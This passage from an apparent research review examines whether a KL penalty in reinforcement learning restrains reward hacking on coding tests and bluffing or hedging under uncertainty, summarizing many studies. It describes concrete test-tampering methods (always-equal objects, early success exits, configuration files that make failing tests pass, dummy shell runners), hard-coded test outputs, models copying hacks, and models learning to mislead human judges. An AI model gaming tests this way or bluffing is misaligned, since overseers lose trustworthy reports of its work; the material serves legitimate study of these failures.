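Suppose a task asks for a function that converts whole numbers to Roman numerals, and the model can see three tests, for 4, 9 and 40. This program passes all three:

```python
def to_roman(n):
    if n == 4:
        return "IV"
    if n == 9:
        return "IX"
    return "XL"
```

A fourth test, for 14, fails because the function returns "XL" instead of "XIV". The function special-cases the first three tests, which means it passes them without solving the general problem.

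Tampering changes how the tests run or how the results are recorded, so the function itself can return anything and still pass. The model might delete the test for 14, replace its check with a line that only prints the answer, or stop the test program early with a code that signals success.

Special-casing may be more common than test tampering in a reference model, because ordinary programs are full of lookup tables and branches for particular inputs. Many correct Roman numeral functions, for example, list 4 and 9 separately. A model can also special-case by accident, when it writes an incomplete solution that happens to cover the visible examples. Answers to programming problems rarely need code that shuts down the test program. If tampering starts out rarer, the KL penalty will restrain it more.

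But once tampering appears in training, it may spread faster than hard-coding and make up for its lower starting rate. The same few lines work on every problem, as in Countdown-Code, while hard-coded outputs must be different for each one.

### How often models cheat before reinforcement learning

Few studies measure either behavior before reinforcement learning, and none discussed here gives separate starting rates for both on the same tasks. Tampering, at least, can be very rare at first. Qwen3-4B redefines the function that will run the tests, or tries to, in about 0.09% of its answers to LeetCode problems when the prompt mentions only that function's name.

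EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, measured a similarly low rate in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers wrote coding problems with deliberately vulnerable checkers, each with a hint from which the model could work out the exploit. After a single step of fine-tuning, the model exploited the checker in about 0.03% of attempts. As they continued fine-tuning it on examples of other exploits, the rate on these problems rose to 61%. The training was SFT, so the result is evidence about the starting rate and how easily the habit spreads, but not about the KL penalty.

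Most of the early exploits looked accidental. In 35 of the 56 exploits examined from around step 15, the model reasoned normally, without considering cheating, and happened to write code that fooled the checker. By step 44, only about one in six exploits looked accidental. A developer who searched a model's reasoning for plans to cheat would therefore miss many of the first exploits that reinforcement learning could reward.

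The probability of rare exploits is also hard to estimate. EleutherAI tried starting the model's reasoning with text that led toward cheating, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low because the model usually reached the exploits in other ways. Drawing a very large number of ordinary samples was more reliable.

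### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

The most useful experiments on the penalty began as an attempt to reproduce a result from Anthropic. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a model that learned to hack in Anthropic's coding environments also became misaligned in unrelated situations. They had taught the model about the hacks by describing them in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents about them. Outside researchers don't know the details of Anthropic's training, so we can't use that result to judge the KL penalty.

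Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated both versions at the UK AI Security Institute with the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). For the runs with descriptions in the prompt, they started from Olmo models whose only post-training was SFT. OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models.

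The tasks were competitive programming problems, and the researchers removed any that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. They left three loopholes open. A program could return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with, exit early with a success code, or add a configuration file that makes failing tests appear to pass. All three are tampering by the definition above. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and a separate score for formatting the reasoning correctly had a weight of 1.

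In the first version, the prompt described the loopholes in detail and asked the model not to use them. The researchers trained each model with β set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Each of the four models learned to hack with most of these values, although one Olmo 32B run learned to hack and then stopped.

The clearest comparison is between two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in β. The model hacked at similar rates with β = 0 and β = 0.02, though the penalty seemed to make its written reasoning less likely to mention the hack. The researchers also tried values up to 0.1 on Olmo 32B, along with several ways of describing the hacks. Lower values of β led to hacking sooner and more consistently, so the penalty made some difference, but the researchers ran too few repeats to say precisely how much.

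Even the strongest of these penalties was weak compared with the reward. The training algorithm, DAPO, rescales the scores within each group of answers, as GRPO does. When answers either pass or fail, the rescaled scores of passing and failing answers differ by at least 2 points. At β = 0.1, that gap is at least 20β. Under the odds rule, this is enough for even a one-in-a-million hack to take over on problems that the model can't solve honestly. At β = 0.02, the gap is at least 100β. Penalties of this size might delay hacking, but they wouldn't keep it rare in a run that came close to the optimum.

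Describing a hack in the prompt also raises its starting rate, even if the prompt asks the model not to use it. As with a user's claim in the prompt, the KL penalty doesn't discourage this part of the increase. In another experiment, the researchers trained Olmo 7B six times at β = 0.02, with prompts that ranged from encouraging hacking to forbidding it. The model learned to hack every time, but soonest when the prompt encouraged it.

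### Knowing about a hack and using it

In the second version of the experiment, Golechha and colleagues trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described the hacks, instead of mentioning them in the prompt. After brief instruction tuning, they applied reinforcement learning twice to each model with β = 0.

The documents taught the models about the hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three planted methods 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, the trained models still hacked at a very low rate on coding problems with no hints, while the original models never did.

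That low rate was enough for both Olmo models to learn to hack in both runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The two families differed in post-training as well as size, since the Olmo models had received no post-training before they saw the documents.

In some runs, the researchers accidentally combined the synthetic documents with the prompt that described the hacks. All four models then learned to hack, including both GPT-OSS models. This shows that GPT-OSS could learn these hacks, and it probably hadn't learned them before because it rarely tried them. The broader misalignment that Anthropic had reported appeared in only some of the replication's runs.

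### Hacking with a penalty and no hints

The runs with synthetic documents used no penalty, so they can't show whether one would have helped. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, ran a similar experiment at Meta with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) relative to the model just before reinforcement learning. The planted loopholes were essentially the same as in the earlier runs, and the prompt did not mention hacking. All four models they trained (two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B) learned to hack within 500 steps.

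This experiment also provides the most direct evidence on special-casing. To check which programs really worked, Hu and colleagues ran them through a second evaluator that blocked the planted loopholes but used the same test inputs. The Qwen models sometimes passed this stricter check, mainly because they had hard-coded the test cases. Hard-coding was another way to earn the reward, separate from the planted hacks, and the penalty didn't prevent it.

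Hu and colleagues don't report how often the models hard-coded outputs before training, and they didn't repeat these runs without a penalty, so we can't tell how much special-casing increased or whether the penalty slowed it. In other runs, with no penalty and with the hacks described in the prompt, all four models also learned to hack. But those runs started from different checkpoints and drew fewer samples per problem, so comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of β.

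### When tampering is already common

Tampering isn't always rare at the start of training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with a KL penalty of β = 0.001. The models' programs could redefine the function that ran the tests, but Wu and Tang never prompted the models to do this. They chose models from before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became standard, so that any hacking would come from this training.

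A large share of answers redefined the test function from the first step. Most of these answers earned little reward because the new function contained real checks that the model's own solution failed. Wu and Tang call this failed hacking. It could also be an ordinary programming habit, since people often write a few tests alongside their code. If so, the models began with a harmless habit that needed only a small change to become a working hack.

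Over roughly the next 15 steps, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, but they rarely succeeded. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully, by replacing the checks with statements that only printed the results. Wu and Tang saw this pattern with five random seeds for each model. In the final evaluation, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. Copies trained without access to the test function hacked 2.5% and 1.9% of the time, respectively, when later given access.

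The change seems to have come from a lack of reward for honest solutions. On a mixture of easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B still returned to hacking. The fewer correct answers the researchers let contribute to each update, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This fits the earlier calculation in which hard-coding grew by replacing failures.

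The hack also replaced honest solutions, as it had in Countdown-Code. Phi-4-mini trained with access to the test function solved only 1.2% of the LeetCode test problems when that access was removed, compared with 15.2% for the copy trained without access.

Wu and Tang did not run the experiment without a KL penalty. At β = 0.001, the penalty was so small compared with the reward that removing it would probably have made little difference. They also trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and they ended up hacking 79.0% and 75.2% of the time.

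### Models that find hacks, and models that don't

Larger models can also discover hacks without descriptions or synthetic documents. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, both learned to cheat when trained on a wide range of vulnerable coding tasks. On one group of tasks, Kimi most often hard-coded the expected outputs, while GPT-OSS-120B mostly overwrote the tests or read the expected outputs from the test files and returned them. GPT-OSS-120B also replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success. Kimi started with a lower tendency to hack and was harder to train.

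These runs show that the starting rate of hacking can be high enough for training to find hacks without help, but they used no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have stopped the hacking. GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack in these runs, so its failure to hack in the UK experiment doesn't reflect a general resistance to hacking. These runs had a wider range of loopholes, which gives a model more chances to find one, and used a sequence of tasks chosen to encourage exploration.

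EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to produce hacking by varying reinforcement learning on about 750 vulnerable coding problems, mainly with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that a weak set of tests had missed. The write-up doesn't give a KL weight.

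The researchers then used SFT to separate what the models could do from what they tended to do, training Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on 13 types of exploit and testing them on 13 others. When asked to find exploits, both models succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suggests that Qwen's lower inclination to use exploits is related to the slow learning it saw in reinforcement learning.

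Wu and Tang trained Qwen3-8B to hack 75% of the time, so the Qwen3 family isn't immune. In their experiment, the same simple change to one function worked on every problem, while EleutherAI's problems required 26 different kinds of exploit. A model that finds one of these exploits may get no reward for using it on the next problem.

The table summarizes the training runs whose penalty settings bear on the question.

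| Study | Cheating before reinforcement learning | KL weight | Same setup without a penalty? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues, hacks described in the prompt | Made more likely by the description | 0, 0.005 and 0.02; up to 0.1 for Olmo 32B | Yes | All four models learned to hack at most weights |
| Golechha and colleagues, synthetic documents | Very rare, but above zero | 0 | No penalty used | Both Olmo models learned to hack; neither GPT-OSS model did |
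| Hu and colleagues, synthetic documents | No rate given | 0.01 | No | All four models learned to hack; the Qwen models also hard-coded outputs |
| Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B | Frequent attempts, mostly unsuccessful | 0.001 | No | Hacked 99.9% and 78.9% of the time |
| EleutherAI, Qwen3 | No rate given for the main runs | Not given | Not reported | Learned slowly or not at all unless asked to hack |

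### Cheating in released models

Models that companies have released also cheat on coding tests. In 2025 the evaluation organization METR reported that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had replaced the timing function to make its code appear faster in a speed test. METR also saw behavior resembling reward hacking in a preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this more systematically by changing the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, if the task implied that a function should return 4, a test might require 5. They told the models to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed had broken the instructions.

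Cheating was common on SWE-bench, where models fix bugs in real software projects. When the researchers changed one expected value in the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter, self-contained problems, it cheated on only 2.9%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but OpenAI's newer models showed less improvement.

Zhong and colleagues also recorded how the models cheated, and tampering was not consistently rarer than special-casing. On the version of SWE-bench with one changed value, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the test, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited it. Another version kept the original check and added a contradictory one, which made ordinary special-casing harder because a simple lookup table can't return two different outputs for the same input. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder again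 edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including functions that counted their calls and changed their answer accordingly.

On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt asked it to implement the function and pass all the tests, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and report any faulty test. Under the odds rule, this change in wording had the same effect as changing the reward gap by about 7β. The 92% rate is partly due to conflicting instructions, since the looser prompt asked for all the tests to pass. Even so, a developer who measures the starting rate with a careful prompt could greatly underestimate it for training prompts that simply ask for passing code.

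Every task in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), by contrast, has an honest solution. Models do multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or speeding up a program, and the benchmark records shortcuts such as skipping steps, reading leaked answers and changing the scoring code. The shortcut rate on the standard tasks was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.8% for o3. Special-casing was a leading type of cheating for only one of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

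The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on SFT, cheated 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time. This suggests reinforcement learning increases cheating, but the models' post-training differed in other ways too. R1-Zero never went through V3's fine-tuning, so we can't treat V3's rate as R1-Zero's starting rate. V3 mostly read leaked answers, while R1-Zero mostly skipped steps and tampered. To know whether training amplified habits the base model already had, we would need the base model's rates.

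Models cheated more when tasks became harder to solve honestly. Thaman created versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and more checks, but left the same shortcuts available. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%, and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude's increase is too small to be reliable on its own, but the rate rose for all 13 models. If a reference model also cheats more on hard problems, an average over easy and hard problems will understate its cheating rate on the hard ones, where training has the most failures to replace.

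Neither benchmark reports a KL weight for the models it tests. These results show that cheating persists in released models and that some companies have reduced it, but not whether those companies used a KL penalty or how much it helped.

More recent results suggest that even models that seldom cheat when working alone may copy cheating from others. Hu and colleagues showed released models solutions to other problems, written by a Qwen model that had learned to hack, and asked them to solve new ones. After ten such examples, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted confirmed hacks 84.9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.5%. The rate was 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The hack in these examples was a configuration file that looked like ordinary test infrastructure. When the examples came from a Gemma model that simply ended the test program early, the rates fell to 18.6% for Claude Opus 4.7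 and 14.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

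## When a model is unsure, does training teach it to bluff or to hedge?

In the experiments that have measured it, training mostly teaches models to bluff, because the usual grading gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Bluffing means giving a confident answer that the model's own uncertainty doesn't warrant. Hedging means giving a vague or non-committal answer because it is safer under the grader rather than because the question calls for it. Both are common in human writing, so a reference model will do some of each, and the KL penalty for doing more of either is small. Which one increases depends mainly on the grading. Several studies of bluffing report their KL setting, but none compares runs that differ only in the penalty. There is much less evidence on hedging.

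### When guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. If a model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p - c(1-p)$ points on average. This is more than zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With c = 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%. A guess with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 20% chance loses 2.2.

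We can put these averages into the odds rule because a model that can't tell its right guesses from its wrong ones can only choose how often to guess. Suppose the reference model says "I don't know" 30% of the time on questions where its guesses are right 20% of the time, and β = 0.1. With c = 0, guessing earns 2β more on average than "I don't know", which falls from 30% to 5% of answers at the optimum. With c = 3, guessing earns 22β less and practically disappears. The first change requires a divergence of 0.19 nats and the second 1.2 nats, so the same KL penalty allows either outcome.

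### Why pretrained models make plausible errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why the starting model guesses at all. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. They test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

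$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

$|V|$ is the number of valid answers to a question, and $|E|$ is the number of plausible wrong ones. If these vary between questions, the bound uses the largest $|V|$ and the smallest $|E|$. The last term, $\delta$, measures a mild form of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining tends to keep small. If the model misjudges 10% of the statements and the last two terms are negligible, it will write errors at least 20% of the time.

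Birthdays are a clear example. They follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't learned, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

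Whether the KL penalty discourages guessing depends on how often the reference model names any date at all. A particular wrong date may have a probability below 1%, but all the dates together can make up nearly all of the model's answers. In that case, the penalty doesn't discourage guessing and instead discourages a shift toward "I don't know".

Errors of this kind are not inevitable after further training. A model could answer only the questions covered by a database and say "I don't know" to the rest, though it would then model ordinary text poorly. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives because developers optimize for tests that reward it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. They acknowledge that post-training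 reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their explanation of why guessing survives is an argument about incentives, so we need training experiments to measure the effect.

### Calibrated probabilities and confident wording

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply. Suppose we ask a calibrated model for the year of an event many times, and it says 1912 in 60% of its answers and 1913 in 40%. Over many questions with this 60/40 split, the more common answer will be right about 60% of the time. But each answer may show no sign of doubt, so a user who sees only one can't tell how unsure the model is.

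Base models do well on this first kind of calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured it over the meanings of answers, counting different wordings of the same answer together. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were very well calibrated. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the model further trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. DPO's regularization toward the starting model evidently didn't preserve calibration, although we can't tell from three models how much the strength of that regularization mattered.

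GPT-4 is the best-known earlier case. OpenAI's 2023 technical report plotted the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots, which don't give a KL setting.

Training can damage this kind of calibration even if it never rewards a wrong answer. Suppose a calibrated model gives a question's four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and a right answer earns 1 point. If the model can't distinguish this question from others it is equally unsure about, each option's average reward equals its probability of being right. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the favorite option 99%. Accuracy rises from 42% to 60% because the model used to sometimes pick options it considered unlikely. The KL divergence is only 0.47 nats, since the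 favorite was already the most probable option. The model's probabilities no longer show that it was unsure, although it hasn't learned to deceive anyone.

This sharpening fits Yao and colleagues' finding that post-trained models are firmer. It may also explain a result in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, even though some of its answers were wrong. The description of the run doesn't give a KL setting. The starting confidence of 0.88 also isn't the base model's, because Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained by distillation from larger Qwen3 models.

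In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how models express certainty and doubt in words. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine released models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families. The models rarely expressed doubt unless prompted to say how certain they were. Across the prompts that asked for the model's level of certainty, its reasoning or both, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong.

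A plain statement can mislead people even without words that express certainty. In an experiment with trivia questions, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on answers that expressed certainty. When the wording expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look up the answer instead.

Zhou and colleagues also found that base models expressed doubt more often, and certainty less often, than models trained on human feedback. But when researchers ask a base model to state its confidence as a number, the number is often far too high.

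### Stated confidence after training

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B before and after reinforcement learning. They used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so the model would often have reason to be unsure. One run started from the base model, used no KL penalty, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

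They report calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level, its accuracy plus its calibration error equals its average stated confidence. The base model was right 39.7% of the time with a calibration error of 0.53, which implies an average stated confidence of about 93%. After training, it was right 63.0% of the time with an error of 0.37, which implies an average of about 100%, so its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

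Calibration error fell in this test because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. Training didn't require the model to state its confidence, so the reward never depended on it. The increase in confidence must therefore have carried over from learning to answer.

Preference training can also reward stated confidence directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical answers and added a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, even when the benchmark had marked the answer as worse.

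They then trained two SFT models with PPO, using an initial KL coefficient of 0.01 for Llama3-8B and 0.05 for Mistral-7B. In the ordinary version, the training prompts didn't ask for confidence. In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model's preference for high numbers could affect training. The table shows results on multiple-choice questions about common sense, which the models answered without written reasoning. It also includes the average confidence implied by the same addition.

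| Model | KL coefficient | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SFT | – | 71.8% | 0.21 | 93% |
| After ordinary PPO | 0.01 | 76.4% | 0.17 | 94% |
| After PPO with requests for confidence | 0.01 | 77.5% | 0.22 | Nearly 100% |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | – | 77.4% | 0.16 | 94% |
| After ordinary PPO | 0.05 | 77.5% | 0.18 | 95% |
| After PPO with requests for confidence | 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.18 | 95% |

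Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, PPO lowered the calibration error in nine of 12 comparisons (six sets of questions, each with and without written reasoning). When the model was asked to state its confidence during training, the error rose above the SFT model's in nine of the 12. The clearest harm therefore appeared when the stated confidence was part of what the reward model scored.

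The KL penalty didn't keep Llama3-8B from stating nearly full confidence on these questions. This is unsurprising, because the model probably already wrote "10" often on the scale of 0 to 10. If a model gives a confidence of 10 half the time, switching to always giving it produces a divergence of only 0.69 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.007 points at β = 0.01.

Mistral-7B changed less than Llama under a penalty five times as large, but its learning rate was also a fifth of Llama's, and it had a different reward model. Leng and colleagues didn't train either model without a penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the larger penalty helped.

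### Losing the habit of refusing

A model can also bluff by answering a question that has no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition math problems, using a KL coefficient of 0.001. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing, so c was 0.

One study measured how often four models refused to answer unanswerable questions before and after training. Its three test sets covered math problems with missing or contradictory information and factual questions that nobody can answer. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three test sets, and most ended close to zero. On one set of unanswerable math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before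 training and 8% after.

The KL penalty was very weak here. A fall in refusals from 30% to 8% requires a divergence of at least 0.15 nats, for which the penalty is only 0.00015 points at β = 0.001. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns an average of 0.01 points more than refusing, which is ten times β. Shi and colleagues didn't run the same training without a penalty, but removing such a small one would probably have changed little.

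After training, the model refused unanswerable questions less often, although none of the training problems was meant to be unanswerable. Refusing an answerable problem never earned any reward, so the model learned to avoid refusing, even on questions where refusing was right.

Changing the rewarded examples reversed the result. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. They kept the models, the algorithm and the KL coefficient the same. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable math problems, up from 30% before training. The base version refused 81%, compared with 1% after the original training.

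One model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, still refused only 4% of these problems when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable. Raising that share to 30% or 50% taught it to refuse. It may have sampled refusals too rarely to learn from the smaller share, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### More convincing wrong answers

When people judge the answers, a model can also gain approval by defending a wrong answer better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), with questions about long passages and with programming problems. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on examples, then trained them with PPO. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on judgments of this task and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest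 tests.

They paid 35 people to spend up to three minutes judging each answer, and ten programming students to spend up to ten minutes judging each program. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output, counting only cases that the model got wrong both before and after PPO.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
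| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly more time on them and writing slightly more tests.

Some of the misleading behavior was already present before PPO. Both versions of the question-answering model tended to invent evidence for their answers, but judges found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing. The earlier model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, while the trained model defended its choice consistently. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests judges thought of. This resembles special-casing, but the judges' tests were not the ones used in training.

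Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness, using the official answers and all the unit tests. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the original rewards. The imperfect reward therefore seems to cause most of the effect.

They don't state a KL setting, so we can't tell whether a penalty was active. They also didn't measure how uncertain the models were, so some of the wrong answers may be confident mistakes instead of bluffs, though the result is the same for the person judging them.

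### When training might reward hedging

The reward models researchers have examined mostly give lower scores to expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues found that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements of certainty 0.82, and statements of doubt −1.86. If training used these scores directly at β = 0.1, the gap between a plain statement and a doubtful one would be 59β. Under the odds rule, that gap would eliminate nearly all expressions of doubt, however common in the reference model.

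*One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same bias in other reward models. All the models it tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average. A debiasing method reduced the bias, so it isn't inevitable.

Penalizing doubt is sometimes right, because expressing doubt makes an answer less useful when the answer is correct and the model has good evidence for it. But a reward model often can't distinguish justified doubt from unjustified doubt, so it may penalize both.

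Raters create the opposite incentive when they fear a harmful answer more than an unhelpful one. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an earlier assistant often gave evasive answers to sensitive questions, which they attributed to crowdworkers rewarding evasion in response to harmful requests. Evasive text is as ordinary as agreement, so we expect a KL penalty to do little against it.

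A reward for factual accuracy could have a similar effect if it ignores how much information an answer contains. Suppose a grader scores an answer by the share of its claims that are true. An answer with eight true claims out of ten scores 0.8. An answer with two safe claims, both true, scores 1, though it may be much less informative. Counting true claims and subtracting a penalty for false ones would reward detail again, but the size of the penalty would still determine when a model scores higher by leaving a claim out.

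*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on questions with checkable answers, with a separate reward for saying "I don't know." Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, as the guessing threshold would suggest. The paper's conclusion doesn't mention a KL penalty.

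Training on Shi and colleagues' unanswerable math problems could also teach hedging. Refusing earns a point if the problem has no answer, and answering earns a point if the answer is right. Suppose a hard problem has a 20% chance of being unanswerable, and the model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right. Refusing then earns more on average, even though the problem probably has an answer. In a manual check, about 13% of the problems meant to be unanswerable failed to meet the researchers' criteria, so training may have rewarded some refusals on problems with valid answers.

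With the 10% mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on answerable math problems fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems. Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the lost answers were refusals. The model also refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but they didn't test it on factual questions that do have answers. It may have learned to recognize unanswerable questions, or just to refuse most factual questions.

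This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing hedging grow under a stated KL penalty. Refusals increased at β = 0.001, but they were correct on the questions where the researchers counted them. None of the experiments measures unwarranted vagueness or refusal before and after training at a known β. So we have good reason to expect hedging under some graders, but no measurement of how much the KL penalty restrains it.

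### Rewards that score stated confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and refusing, a model can answer and say how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues tested a reward that makes honesty about this number pay. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The second part is the Brier score, which forecasters use to assess probabilities. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of $q = p$. That reward is $p^2$, so answers that are more likely to be right still earn more. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 points on average if the model states 20%, but loses 0.6 points if it states 100%. The reward therefore strongly discourages bluffing without encouraging refusal, since an honest guess never earns less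 than zero on average.

A logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities when used alone, but adding it to the reward for correctness can make a wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0.

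*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a simpler penalty, the absolute difference between the model's probability for its chosen option and 1 if that option is correct or 0 if it is wrong. This penalty can reward overconfidence. If an option has a 70% chance of being right, a probability of 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, while a probability of 100% gives only 0.30. Squaring the difference fixes the problem, because the average penalty is then 0.21 at 70% and 0.30 at 100%.

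With the Brier reward, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on the training task fell to 0.03, compared with 0.53 for the base model and 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 62.1%, close to the 63.0% from ordinary reinforcement learning. On the six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, about half that of the base model. The model's stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, so it hadn't just learned to give the same moderate confidence every time.

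Leng and colleagues tested two methods that don't need known answers. One fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The other rates the answer without its confidence score and compares the rating with a running average. High confidence then adds reward if the answer is above average and subtracts it otherwise. With the same KL coefficient as in ordinary PPO, the second method cut Llama3-8B's calibration error on the common-sense questions from 0.17 to 0.05.

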